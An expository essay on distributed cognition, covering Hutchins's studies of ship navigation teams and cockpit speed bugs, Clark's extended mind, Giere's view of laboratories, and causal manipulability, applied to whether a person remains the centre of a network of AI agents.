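# Distributed cognition and human-AI systems: does the human remain at the centre?

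## The question and the terms it uses

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as something people and artifacts do together. The field took its present name in the mid-1980s. Its central figure is Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked out much of the approach by watching ship's navigators and airline pilots work.

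A navigator who plots a ship's position by hand takes compass bearings on two or three landmarks, draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and reads the position where the lines cross. The chart and instruments do much of the work of finding the position, but the navigator sees every intermediate result. If one line passes a mile from where the others cross, the navigator notices and takes that bearing again.

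A purchasing manager might type one instruction asking a group of AI agents which of a dozen suppliers could deliver a part by March, and come back an hour later to a finished report. By then, one agent has split up the job, several have searched, another has compared prices and another has written the text. The manager is involved only at the start and the end, while the work in between passes from one program to the next.

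In both cases, a person gets cognitive work done with the help of artifacts. It is harder to say whether the person holds the same position in both, and the answer depends on what a few terms mean.

### A perspective and its unit of analysis

In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) describes distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition. From this perspective, any cognitive process, such as remembering, inferring or deciding, arises from interactions among parts, which may be neurons, people or artifacts.

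Hutchins's everyday example is the queue. People waiting at a counter form a line, and their positions show the order in which they arrived and change as customers leave, so nobody has to remember the order. Each person still has to see the row of bodies as a queue, which is a mental act, and can then work out who is next and how long the wait will be. But the line itself forms in the space the customers share. He points out that a line is more predictable than a crowd, and he attributes this to the whole arrangement rather than to any individual mind.

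Hutchins says that no experiment could prove or disprove the distributed cognition perspective, because it makes no empirical claims. It is a choice about the scale at which to study cognition. Similarly, an economist may count a shopper as one unit where a neuroscientist finds billions of interacting cells, and neither has refuted the other. Hutchins contrasts the perspective with hypotheses framed within it, such as the "extended mind" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, the claim that a mind sometimes reaches beyond the brain into the environment. That claim picks out some cases of cognition and excludes others, so evidence can count for or against it.

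The literature has not always kept the two apart. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) call the approach a theory and list principles that "widely apply". One is that people offload cognitive effort to the environment whenever practical, which observation could contradict. Hutchins's later formulation is tidier. Under it, calling the manager and the AI agents a distributed cognitive system establishes almost nothing, since the same description fits a queue at a post office. The informative questions are which elements the system has, how they are related, and what each contributes.

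Anyone asking those questions must first decide where to draw the boundary of the unit of analysis, the system whose cognitive properties they are describing. Suppose a shopper comes home with all twenty items that the household needed. This looks like a feat of memory if the unit is the shopper's head, but not if the unit also includes a written list. Hutchins's encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* (2001) adopts the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that the boundary should leave nothing inexplicable. In practice, the entry adds, this usually means drawing the boundary where little information crosses it.

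For Hollan and colleagues, the elements of a cognitive process belong together because of what they do for one another, wherever they are. They found it productive to treat a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit as one unit. By the same reasoning, a program running in a data centre on another continent can belong to the same unit as the person who typed the request.

Researchers using this approach look for three kinds of distribution. Cognitive processes may be spread across the members of a group, between a person's mind and the material surroundings, or through time, so that the products of earlier work change the nature of later work. A shopping list written on Monday and used on Friday is an example of the third kind.

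### Representational states and cognitive artifacts

A researcher follows a process through such a system by tracking representational states. In *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*, Mark Perry, a researcher at Brunel University London, quotes Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, which defines a representational state as "a configuration of the elements in a medium that can be interpreted as a ...". Perry also reports that Hutchins defines computation as the propagation of such states from one medium to another. For example, a telephone number starts as ink on a card, becomes spoken digits when someone reads it out, and ends as digits on a second person's keypad. The medium changes twice, but the information stays the same unless someone mishears a digit.

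The manager's report has a similar history. A typed sentence becomes a list of subtasks, then search results, then a table, and finally a paragraph of advice. Each is a representational state in a file or message that a person with access could read, though nobody in the example does.

The things that carry and change these states are called cognitive artifacts. The psychologist Donald Norman brought the term into use. His 1991 definition, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, covers any device made to "maintain, display, or operate upon information" in order to represent something. A city map qualifies because someone made it to represent the city.

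Hutchins's *Cognitive Artifacts* (1999) also starts with physical objects that humans make to aid cognition, such as a string tied round a finger, a calendar or a computer. It then adds examples of people using things that were made for another purpose or not made at all. Student bartenders learn to keep track of a long order by the shapes of the glasses and their places on the bar, and Micronesian navigators use the night sky as a compass with 32 points. Hutchins concludes that the concept refers less to a category of objects than to a category of processes, in which a person coordinates skills with some kind of structure. Because people do make AI systems, a narrower sense is enough for them: a cognitive artifact is a made thing that holds, displays or transforms information and so changes how someone does a cognitive task.

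The change can be large. Hutchins, following the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, thinks it is not quite right to say that a calculator amplifies arithmetic or that a list amplifies memory. Someone who writes something down and reads it later has used writing and reading in place of recall, and their memory is no stronger than before.

*Cognition, Distributed* gives the example of a navigator working out the speed of a ship that covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. With pencil and paper, this takes algebra and a conversion of units. With a nomogram, a printed sheet with one scale each for distance, time and speed, the navigator lays a ruler across the two known values and reads the answer, about 17 knots, where it crosses the third scale. The sheet's design rules out the errors possible in algebra. The navigator aligns the ruler carefully and reads a scale, using skills quite unlike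 the mathematics the whole procedure performs. Hutchins insists on distinguishing the skills needed to operate an artifact from the computation the operation achieves, because we can learn little about the computation from the skills. The difference is extreme when a person types one sentence to a group of AI agents.

*Cognitive Artifacts* makes two further points relevant to computers. People may lose the skills an artifact displaces because they no longer practise them. Unlike other cognitive artifacts, computers may mimic some of what people do as well as reorganise it.

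### AI agents and networks of them

An AI agent, which takes the mimicry further than a calculator does, is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software or other agents. For example, a model acts as an agent when it runs a search, reads the results, decides that they are out of date, searches again and saves a table to a file, but not when it answers a question as a chatbot and stops. The user supplies the goal, and the model selects at least some of the steps.

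A network of AI components consists of several models, agents or programs that pass outputs to one another, so that each gets most of its input from the others. The manager's instruction goes to the agent that divides up the work, while the agent that writes the report may receive only notes and tables that other agents have produced.

Artificial networks of this kind are older than today's AI agents. In the 1990s Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst built simulations in which each "individual" was a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections among simple units. According to *Cognition, Distributed*, the individuals developed a shared vocabulary by interacting with one another. In later simulations they developed short conventional sequences of words, which the researchers interpreted as the beginnings of syntax. The sequences arose only when the individuals had to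 represent their world and share those representations at the same time. Individuals that learned alone also came to represent the world, but they did not develop the conventional code. The simulations were simple by present standards, and their vocabulary was far more limited than that of a supplier report, but they show that a network of artificial parts can have a property that none of its parts has alone.

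Such networks also make the rule for drawing boundaries harder to apply. Traffic is heavy among the agents but very low between them and the manager, who sends one sentence and receives one report. Cutting where traffic is low would therefore put the manager outside the system, but without the manager, it is inexplicable why the system produced a report about suppliers at all. So Bateson's principle and the usual way of applying it give different boundaries here, though they agree well enough for a ship's bridge.

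### What "manipulable" means

A person can belong to a system and still have little power to change what it does. The term for that power is manipulability, which philosophers of causation have defined precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which, if C causes E, changing C in the right way is a way of changing E.

"In the right way" rules out the common mistake of treating a sign of something as its cause. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both. Someone who observes a low reading should expect bad weather, so P(storm | low reading) is greater than P(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks a value set by an intervention rather than one merely observed.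 Similarly, a message on the manager's screen saying that work is on schedule may be an excellent sign of how the work is going, even though editing the message would not change the work.

The philosopher James Woodward sets four conditions for a proper intervention. Suppose the manager wants to know whether restricting the agents to official price lists changes which supplier they recommend.

- The intervention alone must fix the variable. If an agent can quietly loosen the restriction later, the manager has not set it.
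- It must not affect the outcome by another route. If the manager also lets slip a liking for one supplier, that remark may do the work. The encyclopedia's parallel is a drug trial in which taking the pill helps patients through the placebo effect while the drug itself does nothing.
- Nothing that prompts the intervention may affect the outcome separately. News of a factory fire would break this condition if it both led the manager to impose the restriction and changed what the searches turned up.
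- Other causes of the outcome, apart from those through which the restriction itself works, must stay as they were, so nobody may swap in a newer model on the same afternoon.

The effect of the restriction is then the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, in the same background circumstances. When an AI model gives different outputs to the same input, as often happens, the effect is the difference in expected values, which is the average outcome over many runs with the restriction minus the average without it.

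On Woodward's and Pearl's accounts, an intervention is any causal process of the right form, so it need not involve a human being. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. This generality suits a theory of causation, but it leaves out three practical matters that concern a person trying to steer something.

The person has to be able to reach the control. A setting in a message between two agents may determine the whole report even though the manager has no way to change it.

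The person also has to predict which way the outcome will move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the effect of changing one cause can depend on the values of the others. Telling the agents to consult more sources may improve a report if one of them discards the unreliable ones, but may make it worse if none does. A manager who doesn't know whether any agent does this can affect the report but can't predict whether the change will improve it.

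The person also has to act in time. An instruction to cancel an order is useless after an agent has placed it. A system is therefore manipulable for a given person when intervening at a point the person knows and can reach changes the outcome in a predictable direction and soon enough to matter.

The word can also be read with the person as the part that is manipulated. The definition allows this because interventions need not be human actions. Suppose the variable is the summary a manager reads and the outcome is the manager's decision. If leaving out one disputed delivery date would reliably turn a refusal into an approval, the manager is manipulable through the summary. Manipulation in this causal sense requires no intention, although in ordinary speech the word suggests cunning. A summarising program that drops awkward details only to save space could have the same effect. Both readings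 can be true of one person at once, since a manager who can redirect the agents with a sentence may choose that sentence based on what the agents have reported.

### The question

Can a person still steer such a system from a single point once many of its parts are AI components that act on one another? That is, is there still a human centre, in any of the several senses of that word, and is it manipulable more in the first sense than in the second? One answer is that a network of AI components, however elaborate, is a tool, meaning an artifact that a person uses for their own purpose and that responds dependably to handling. This answer faces three difficulties. The first is autonomy, since the components choose many of their own actions and respond mostly to one another. The second is opacity, which here means that the designer cannot know the steps that matter to why a system produced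 its output. The third is entanglement, since designers rely on AI systems, including earlier versions of the one they are building, to write, test and understand the next.

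## How a ship's crew and a cockpit compute with artifacts

Hutchins developed his approach by studying systems that contained no AI, where he could see and hear most of what passed between the parts. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) traces the work to a day in November 1980 that he spent on the bridge of a US Navy ship bound for Seattle, though he had come aboard to study the sailors who ran the steam plant. As the ship came in to dock, he wrote down every order to the engines and the helm, 61 in 75 minutes.

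Nobody can safely give orders on a ship without knowing where it is. For most of a voyage, one person can keep track of the position alone. There is less time near land, and in *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins describe how a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port. The main ship in Hutchins's book is a helicopter carrier he calls the Palau. According to Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, its navigation team had up to ten people, who usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes.

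### The position fix, step by step

Suppose the ship is passing a water tower that appears on the chart. A sailor called a bearing taker stands on one side of the bridge with an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. At this point, the tower's direction exists only as a physical relation between the ship and the tower. The bearing taker identifies the tower on the shoreline and turns the sight until its hairline falls on it, so that the angle of the sight represents the tower's direction.

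Next, the bearing taker reads the number under the hairline. The ship's gyrocompass, a motor-driven compass that finds true north without magnetism, sets the scale's orientation. The reading of 181° is therefore the tower's true bearing, one degree past due south. The bearing taker does not have to think of it as a direction, and Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often read the three digits as they would a meter, without thinking about what they meant.

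The bearing taker then reads the digits over a telephone circuit to a recorder on the bridge. Speech leaves no trace, so the recorder has to be listening and the bearing taker has to avoid talking over anyone else. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, together sight three landmarks at an announced moment. Timing matters because at 15 knots the ship moves about 25 feet a second, so a bearing taken ten seconds late is taken from a position about 250 feet further on.

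The recorder writes 181 in the bearing log and repeats it aloud. Anyone on the bridge can now go back to the written bearing. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, an online summary of Hutchins's study, contrasts this sort of record with the reading on the sight, which the next reading replaces.

A plotter standing near the recorder sets 181 on a hoey, a protractor with one swinging arm. The plotter squares the hoey with the north–south lines of the chart, slides it until the edge of the arm touches the printed symbol for the tower, and draws a line, which turns the three digits back into a direction. The tower lies almost due south of the ship, so the ship must be somewhere on this line, which runs almost due north from the tower.

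The plotter does the same for the other two landmarks. Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check. The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and an error in any one bearing makes the triangle larger. If the recorder had heard 191 instead of 181, with the tower 2,000 yards away, the line would have missed the ship's real position by about 350 yards. With only two lines, the plotter would have seen them cross at a single point in the wrong place. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of water under the ship, which the crew can compare with the depths on the chart.

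Before the next round of bearings, the plotter extends the ship's track to where it should be in three minutes and chooses landmarks to sight from there. The information is in pencil marks on the chart until someone tells the bearing takers which landmarks to sight. The choice of landmarks affects how far a small error can shift the ship's plotted position. If a bearing to a landmark 2,000 yards away is off by one degree, the line drawn from that bearing moves sideways by about 35 yards. The point where it crosses a second line also moves by about 35 yards if the lines meet at a right angle, but by about 200 yards (35 ÷ sin 10°) if they meet at 10°. A good plotter therefore picks landmarks that lie in well-separated directions.

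In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg quotes Hutchins on the steps a crew takes to compute its ship's position: "Each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it." According to Blomberg, Hutchins's point is that these trivial steps, in the proper order, make up the computation. The order depends partly on naval rank. Giere observes in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* that the navigator has to outrank the people taking the sightings in order to direct them, and that nobody could perform all the steps alone in the time available.

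### The three-minute rule

The plotter can also work out the ship's speed by measuring the distance between two successive fixes on the chart. If the ship has covered 1,500 yards in three minutes, its speed is 15 knots. Navigators get this by dividing the number of yards by 100, a shortcut called the three-minute rule.

A knot is one nautical mile an hour, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes would cover 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 yards in an hour. If we take a nautical mile as 2,000 yards, that is 15 nautical miles, so the ship's speed is 15 knots. For any distance of D yards covered in three minutes, the speed in knots is D × 20 ÷ 2,000, or D ÷ 100.

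The answer is slightly too high. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, according to Practical Sailor's *Time Check*, or about 2,025 yards, so the ship's speed is nearer 14.8 knots. The plotter can also use the rule in reverse to predict the next position. A ship actually making 15 knots would then be about 19 yards past the 1,500-yard mark, which seldom matters when the next fix is three minutes away.

The shortcut depends on the interval. With fixes two minutes apart, the plotter would have to multiply by 30 and divide by 2,000, which few people can do at a glance while a ship is entering harbour. By keeping to three minutes, the crew can rely on the clock and the choice of units instead of doing the multiplication and division themselves.

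Calculating speed the long way takes more work than people tend to notice. The mariner's blog Kennebec Captain (2009) quotes Hutchins's estimate that doing it with pencil and paper or a calculator takes many tens of steps, counting each written symbol or key press as a step. The user also has to know not to multiply distance by time, since neither paper nor a calculator prevents that mistake. With the three-minute rule, the user only has to drop two zeros.

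### Handling a tool and what the handling computes

Dropping the two zeros and laying the ruler across the nomogram both illustrate Hutchins's central claim about tools, that what a person does to operate a tool can be quite different from the computation this achieves.

The hoey shows how large the difference can be. Let the tower's position be (a, b), measured in yards east and north from a corner of the chart, and let the ship's unknown position be (x, y). If the tower's true bearing from the ship is β, then

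(a − x) cos β = (b − y) sin β.

This equation describes the line on which the ship must lie. A second landmark gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives x and y. The plotter gets the same result, without writing an equation or knowing what a cosine is, by turning an arm to a mark, sliding an edge up to a symbol, drawing a line, and seeing where two lines cross.

Much of the computation was done before the plotter arrived. Surveyors measured where the tower stands, chart-makers drew it to scale, and an instrument maker divided the hoey's rim into degrees. Hutchins considers the gradual accumulation of such structure in a trade's tools, over centuries, to be a cognitive process itself. The plotter relies on this work without having to understand it, and can still judge the result by the size of the triangle.

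As a second example, Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how two pilots keep track of minimum speeds when preparing to land a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so before landing the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which let the aircraft fly safely at lower speeds. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Flying below it brings the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

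About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight on a gauge, say 121,600 pounds, and turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps also at 15°, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40°. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to those speeds.

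Later, as the aircraft slows, the needle moves round the dial towards the first bug. The pilot who is flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot moves the handle. They need to remember what each bug stands for, but not the speed it marks. They judge whether the needle is close to the bug instead of recalling a speed, reading the scale and comparing the two.

Hutchins thinks the bugs allow the crew to do the job by a different process, in which the cockpit as a whole stores the speeds. He thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people usually do, because they do nothing to the pilots' own memories. His evidence is a close description of where the speeds are available and how pilots use them, based on manuals, simulator recordings and more than 100 flights he took as an observer. He did not test the pilots' recall, and he allows that setting the bugs may also fix the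 numbers in their heads. His evidence therefore shows that pilots can follow the procedure without remembering the speeds, but not that they actually do so.

Another marker, the orange salmon bug, shows the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who is not flying has to call out any deviation of more than five knots. The pilot could subtract one speed from the other, but it is easier to look at the base of the salmon bug, which covers about ten knots on the dial. If the needle points at any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the target.

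Pilots found this use for the base, which nobody had designed for that purpose. A Boeing engineer who had written the specification for a similar dial told Hutchins that the specification did not give the base's width. In the drawings, the base was just narrow enough to avoid hiding more than one large mark on the scale at a time.

Designers can easily destroy such a use. Hollan and colleagues report that when manufacturers replaced the round dial with a strip of numbers on a screen, they inadvertently removed the features that pilots relied on. On their account, pilots seldom think of airspeed as a number, so a display that shows the number well can still make pilots' work harder. One later Boeing cockpit went back to a picture of the old dial.

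### How the Palau's crew replaced its compass

The Palau's crew had to change its procedure without help from designers. An engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass while the ship was entering harbour. The bearing takers could still measure a landmark's relative bearing, which is its angle from the ship's bow. To turn that into a true bearing, the crew also needed the direction the bow was pointing, which it could now get only from a magnetic compass.

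A magnetic compass needs two corrections. The ship's own iron pulls the needle aside by an amount called deviation, and magnetic north differs from true north by an amount called variation. Navigators add both when they are to the east and subtract them when they are to the west. Take a compass heading of 120°, a deviation of 2° east, a variation of 14° east and a relative bearing of 45°:

120° + 2° + 14° + 45° = 181°.

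The crew had been able to read this bearing directly from the gyrocompass. Now each bearing takes three additions, so a fix with three landmarks takes nine, and the crew has to do them in the same three minutes as its other work.

The crew can work faster by adding the first three numbers only once, since they are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its course. Their sum is the ship's true heading, 136°, and adding each relative bearing to it takes five additions in all instead of nine. The saving depends on one person working out the true heading before the others need it, and again whenever the ship turns.

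According to Hutchins, the crew first searched rather chaotically, trying different ways to calculate and share the work, then settled into the kind of stable arrangement one would hope a designer would produce. Some of this was deliberate, but in his analysis the division of labour came mostly from individuals adjusting to what their own part of the task seemed to demand, and the crew had found the solution before any member could have described it.

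An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose the recorder has a few idle seconds between bearings and starts adding in the variation before passing a number on. The plotter notices that the numbers now need one less addition and stops doing that step. Each has made a local change to save effort, and together they have moved part of the computation from one person to the other without either needing a plan of the whole.

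It is harder to be sure that nobody had such a plan, because Hutchins worked from recordings of what the crew said, and a sailor who saw the solution early but kept quiet would have left little trace. The evidence also comes from a single incident, with a trained crew in a strict hierarchy. It does show that people in such a system can rebuild a procedure while using it, and that the result can be orderly even if no one has specified it in full.

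### What the people do

In both settings, people spend much of their time bringing one medium into line with another, which Hutchins calls coordination. A bearing taker matches a hairline to a tower, a plotter matches spoken digits to marks on a hoey, and a pilot matches a weight on a gauge to a page in a booklet. Few of these matches happen by themselves, and when one fails, the information goes no further until someone acts. Hutchins describes the members of the navigation team as a "flexible connective tissue" that keeps information moving when something threatens to interrupt it.

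They also catch mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves, so the finished positions did not reveal how many there had been.

To notice an error, someone has to be able to see or hear it, know enough to find it odd, and be paying attention. It also helps if they think about the task differently from the person who made the error. For example, a bearing taker has no reason to doubt 191 more than 181, but the plotter has to draw the bearing as a line on the chart, where it may look clearly wrong.

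Navy novices began by taking bearings and later moved on to recording and plotting, the same order in which information passed through the team. Someone who received a doubtful number had therefore usually done the job that produced it and could guess what had gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins do not think anyone designed the career path for this purpose.

In one of their cases, a ship lay directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw that a ship sailing to that mark could not be back in time. The right method is to take the four hours available, subtract the time needed to return from the present position, and halve the remainder. If the ship were one hour out, that would leave three hours, so it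 could sail west for another hour and a half and then take two and a half hours to return. The experienced sailor could correct the mistake because the novice was working on a chart in plain view.

Pilots have similar opportunities to catch errors. Before landing, each pilot compares the bugs on their own dial with those on the other pilot's dial and with the card. But both pilots' settings come from the same card, so if the first pilot picked the wrong one, the settings will match and still be wrong. Somebody can catch that error only by comparing the weight printed on the card with the weight on the gauge, which Hutchins notes are normally a few inches apart.

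Working this way does not automatically make a group reliable. Heavy workloads can cause more mistakes and leave people less time to notice them. Hutchins also describes in the book computer simulations of groups in which more communication did not always help.

### The person missing from the computer

Hutchins ends *Cognition in the Wild* by arguing that the computer resembles a person working with symbols in a social and material setting, rather than the mind itself. For decades, cognitive science had taken its picture of the mind from the computer, treating the mind as a device that manipulates symbols according to rules.

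Long multiplication is a small-scale example of computing with an artifact. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads, but most can do it on paper. In Giere's account, which takes the example from the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart, the person sets out the figures, carries out the steps in the right order, and remembers the products of single digits. The person and the written figures together produce the answer, 359,784.

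When Alan Turing described an abstract computing machine in 1936, he began from a person calculating in this way, with pencil, paper and fixed rules. Computers reproduce the changes that such a person makes to the symbols, but without the person's eyes or hands, and without anyone to whom the symbols mean something. Cognitive scientists then took this machine as a model of the person's mind. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, calls this a "fundamental category error" because he thinks it credits the individual mind with abilities that belong to a person working with other people and with things. The sociologist Bruno Latour praised Hutchins's book for making what he called an extraordinary claim, that computers might be good descriptions of sociocultural systems but not of human cognitive functions.

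Minds might still work like computers, even if the computer was first modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. But people's success at arithmetic or navigation, a popular reason for believing this, is poor evidence of a symbol-processing machine in the head, because so much of the symbol processing takes place on paper, where others can see it.

In *Book Review*, Graham Button (1997), a researcher at Xerox, admired the account of navigation but thought that the computational model was wrong about minds to begin with, and that Hutchins was now extending it to society. He thought the description of the crew's work would be just as convincing without any of the cognitive vocabulary. That is largely true for the fix cycle, since a reader can follow the bearing from the sight to the chart without the word "computation". The vocabulary is more useful for comparing systems that look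 nothing alike. With it, one can say that the hoey and the speed bug both replace a calculation with a judgment about position, which is not obvious from a description of either job alone.

The argument about the missing person does not depend on that vocabulary. A machine can take over long multiplication completely because the rules cover everything that can happen on the page. The Palau's rules required a working gyrocompass. When it failed, the crew had to notice that the old procedure no longer gave true bearings, decide what to do instead, and work out by trial and error who should add which numbers.

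## Whether a distributed system has a centre, and whether it is human

When the Palau's gyrocompass failed, people did all the work of finding a new procedure, but it is hard to name one of them as the centre of that work. Writers on distributed cognition disagree about whether such systems have a centre, partly because the word can mean whoever puts a system together, the place most of the information passes through, or the parts that can know things.

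### Who puts the system together

Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers behind the extended mind hypothesis, argues for a human centre in his book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He describes a thinker who recruits whatever mix of resources will solve a problem with the least effort, whether in the head or outside it. For example, someone working out when to order a taxi so they can catch a bus may scribble times on a page. Clark thinks that in some cases like this, the page is part of the machinery of the person's thinking.

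Clark's rule of thumb is the parity principle, which he and Chalmers proposed in 1998. Under this principle, if we would call a process cognitive if it happened in someone's head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. Their best-known example is Otto, an imaginary man with a poor memory who keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address that someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

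Otto still has to write the address down, carry the notebook and open it at the right page. For this reason, Clark holds that human cognition reaches beyond the organism but is centred on it, and above all on the brain. He admits that this is awkward, because an argument for treating the brain and the notebook alike ends up giving the brain a special role. He cites experiments suggesting that people do not favour information in their heads over information in front of them, but something must be choosing between the two impartially, and the obvious candidate is the brain.

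Hutchins, in a commentary on the book, thought that Clark had credited the brain with too much. *Finding the Mind* (Clark, 2010) quotes his complaint that the organisation of these temporary systems was "the central and unsolved problem of the book". Hutchins's solution was that cultural practices do much of the assembling. A cultural practice, in his sense, is something people do in a way that depends on what other people do, such as reading or queuing. Other people taught the traveller with the taxi to use timetables and clock times and to count back from a departure, and these practices largely settle what to write on the page.

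Hutchins makes the same point about chimpanzees. A captive chimpanzee can learn to use number symbols, and something inside the animal changes when it does. But it learns by taking part in an activity with its keepers, and it does not organise that activity alone. He thinks people are in a similar position, because almost everything they think with comes from others.

Clark had already conceded in his footnotes that groups of people did much of the assembling over long stretches of history. Hutchins took this as a reason to ask instead how much of the assembling individuals do and how much groups do, which he called an empirical question. He also noticed that Clark described the brain as "currently" the most active element, and wondered whether Clark expected that to change.

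Clark replied that he and Hutchins were talking about different timescales. People developed long multiplication over centuries, and a child spends years at school learning it, but an adult's brain has only seconds to coordinate the eyes, the hand and the page. Clark credits culture with developing and teaching such methods, and claims only that the brain does the coordinating when someone uses them. Even when several people cooperate, he says, individual brains are the most active elements from moment to moment.

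He also admitted neglecting the social side of cognition, and conceded that he might be overrating the brain even over short periods. Some cultural objects may have come to suit human brains so well that they leave the brain little coordinating to do. Speed bugs, the markers on an airspeed dial, could be an example, since the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near one.

The appeal to timescales works well for one person with pencil and paper, but less well for a team. The Palau's crew reorganised its work while the ship was entering harbour, which is fast compared with cultural change. Several brains did the reorganising, and none was in charge of the new arrangement. Clark's claim that brains do the assembling still holds, but it does not show that the team has a single centre.

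Nobody in this exchange measured what share the brain contributes. Hutchins relied on more than thirty years of fieldwork, and Clark thought the answer would almost certainly differ from case to case. Clark also qualified his claim, calling the brain's contribution "(currently) unique". In the example of the purchasing manager, the AI agent that divides up the job assembles a problem-solving system in minutes or less, the timescale Clark reserved for brains. People built the agent and the manager started it, so humans still did much of the slower work, but a brain no longer does all the fast assembling.

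### Where most of the information passes

In a 2013 paper, Hutchins proposed a way to look for a centre without first deciding who does the assembling. He points out that the extended mind hypothesis assumes a centre, since a mind can extend only from somewhere. Distributed cognition makes no such assumption. Whether a system has a centre, and where its boundaries lie, depends on how densely information flows in one part compared with another. Some systems have one clear centre, and others have several or none.

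By this criterion, Clark may well be right about the cases he chose. Hutchins accepts that the brain can count as the centre when the unit of analysis is one person and the things around them. The answer may be different for a larger unit. Hutchins describes each working flight deck as a cognitive centre in the worldwide system of commercial aviation.

His team's recordings from a Boeing 787 simulator illustrate dense flow. More than half an hour before landing, the first officer read the next leg of the route aloud from a chart while the captain looked at the blank space on the computer display where the next waypoint belonged. When the first officer moved to type it in, both pilots were looking at that space. Eye-tracking equipment recorded this coordination, much of which happened without speech. The centre here is a small region containing both pilots, a chart and a display, rather than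 either pilot alone.

Hutchins also conjectures that intelligent systems of every size have densely connected regions with sparser links between them. He does not expect a uniformly connected network to behave intelligently. If he is right, intelligent systems would rarely lack a centre but would commonly have many. He leaves it to others to make the conjecture testable.

He gives no formula for density in the paper, so anyone applying the criterion has to decide what to count. Take a simplified round of position fixing on the Palau:

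- The plotter gives the recorder the names of three landmarks.
- The recorder passes the three names to the bearing takers by telephone.
- The bearing takers send back three bearings.
- The recorder passes the three bearings to the plotter.
- The plotter reports one position to the officer directing the ship.

The recorder sends or receives 12 of these 13 messages, the plotter 7, the two bearing takers a combined 6, and the officer 1. If the centre is whoever handles the most messages between people, it is the recorder.

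But the plotter also reads the chart, sets the hoey, lines up its arm and draws lines, and the count includes none of these actions. If the instruments are included, the densest region is probably the chart table. Messages also differ in size. A bearing in whole degrees can take 360 values, so it carries at most log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. The three bearings sent by telephone every three minutes therefore carry about 25 bits, roughly as much as three typed characters.

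Blomberg uses this narrow telephone link to question whether the flow of information can mark off the whole team as one system. If a boundary belongs where little information crosses, much more information should flow within the team than between the team and the outside world. He doubts that it does, because the narrow link between the bearing takers and the chart table runs through the middle of the team. Applied strictly, the rule would produce several small systems, such as each bearing taker with a sight, and the recorder and plotter with the log and chart. Hutchins can accept this as a system with several centres, but it is then less clear why the whole team should be the unit of analysis, unless it is because they all share the job of fixing the position.

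### Whether only the people know anything

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere agreed with Hutchins that a cognitive system can include instruments as well as people, but he put the people at its centre for a different reason. In his view, only the people in it can know or intend anything.

In the mid-1980s, Giere spent time at Indiana University's cyclotron, a machine that fires light ions, such as hydrogen, at heavy atomic nuclei. He photographed instruments there without the researchers who used them. He later thought this was a mistake, because the accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gathered the data together. He therefore thought it was unhelpful to ask who was gathering it.

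Giere does not count everything the laboratory depends on as part of the system. The cyclotron ran on electricity from a power station that burned coal from the western United States. He excludes the coal mines because they only make it possible for the machine to produce results and do not affect which results it produces. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, that computer would be part of the system. The test resembles the idea of an intervention, because changing the computer's program could alter what the physicists conclude, whereas cutting off the coal would only stop the experiments.

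Giere's main example became the Hubble Space Telescope. As Vaesen explains in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, its images depend on electronic detectors, computers in space and on the ground, relay satellites and a large staff. Each step slightly changes the signal. Giere calls this arrangement a distributed cognitive system because no person or group could produce the results without the equipment.

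Giere (2006) nevertheless argues that the people are the only sources of agency in such a system. Vaesen reports one of Giere's examples, in which a person uses a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers. Together, the person and computer do what the person could hardly do alone, but it would be odd to say that they together remember the answer or regret forgetting it. Giere concludes that we can call the whole system cognitive and still apply words like "know" and "believe" only to the person.

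He was also resisting the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's suggestion that in high-energy physics, where hundreds of people may work on one experiment for years, the experiment itself had replaced the individual as the knower. Giere thought this view came from insisting that every piece of knowledge needs a special knower that produced it. One can say that physicists have established a result, and that particular people later came to know it, without attributing a mind to the experiment.

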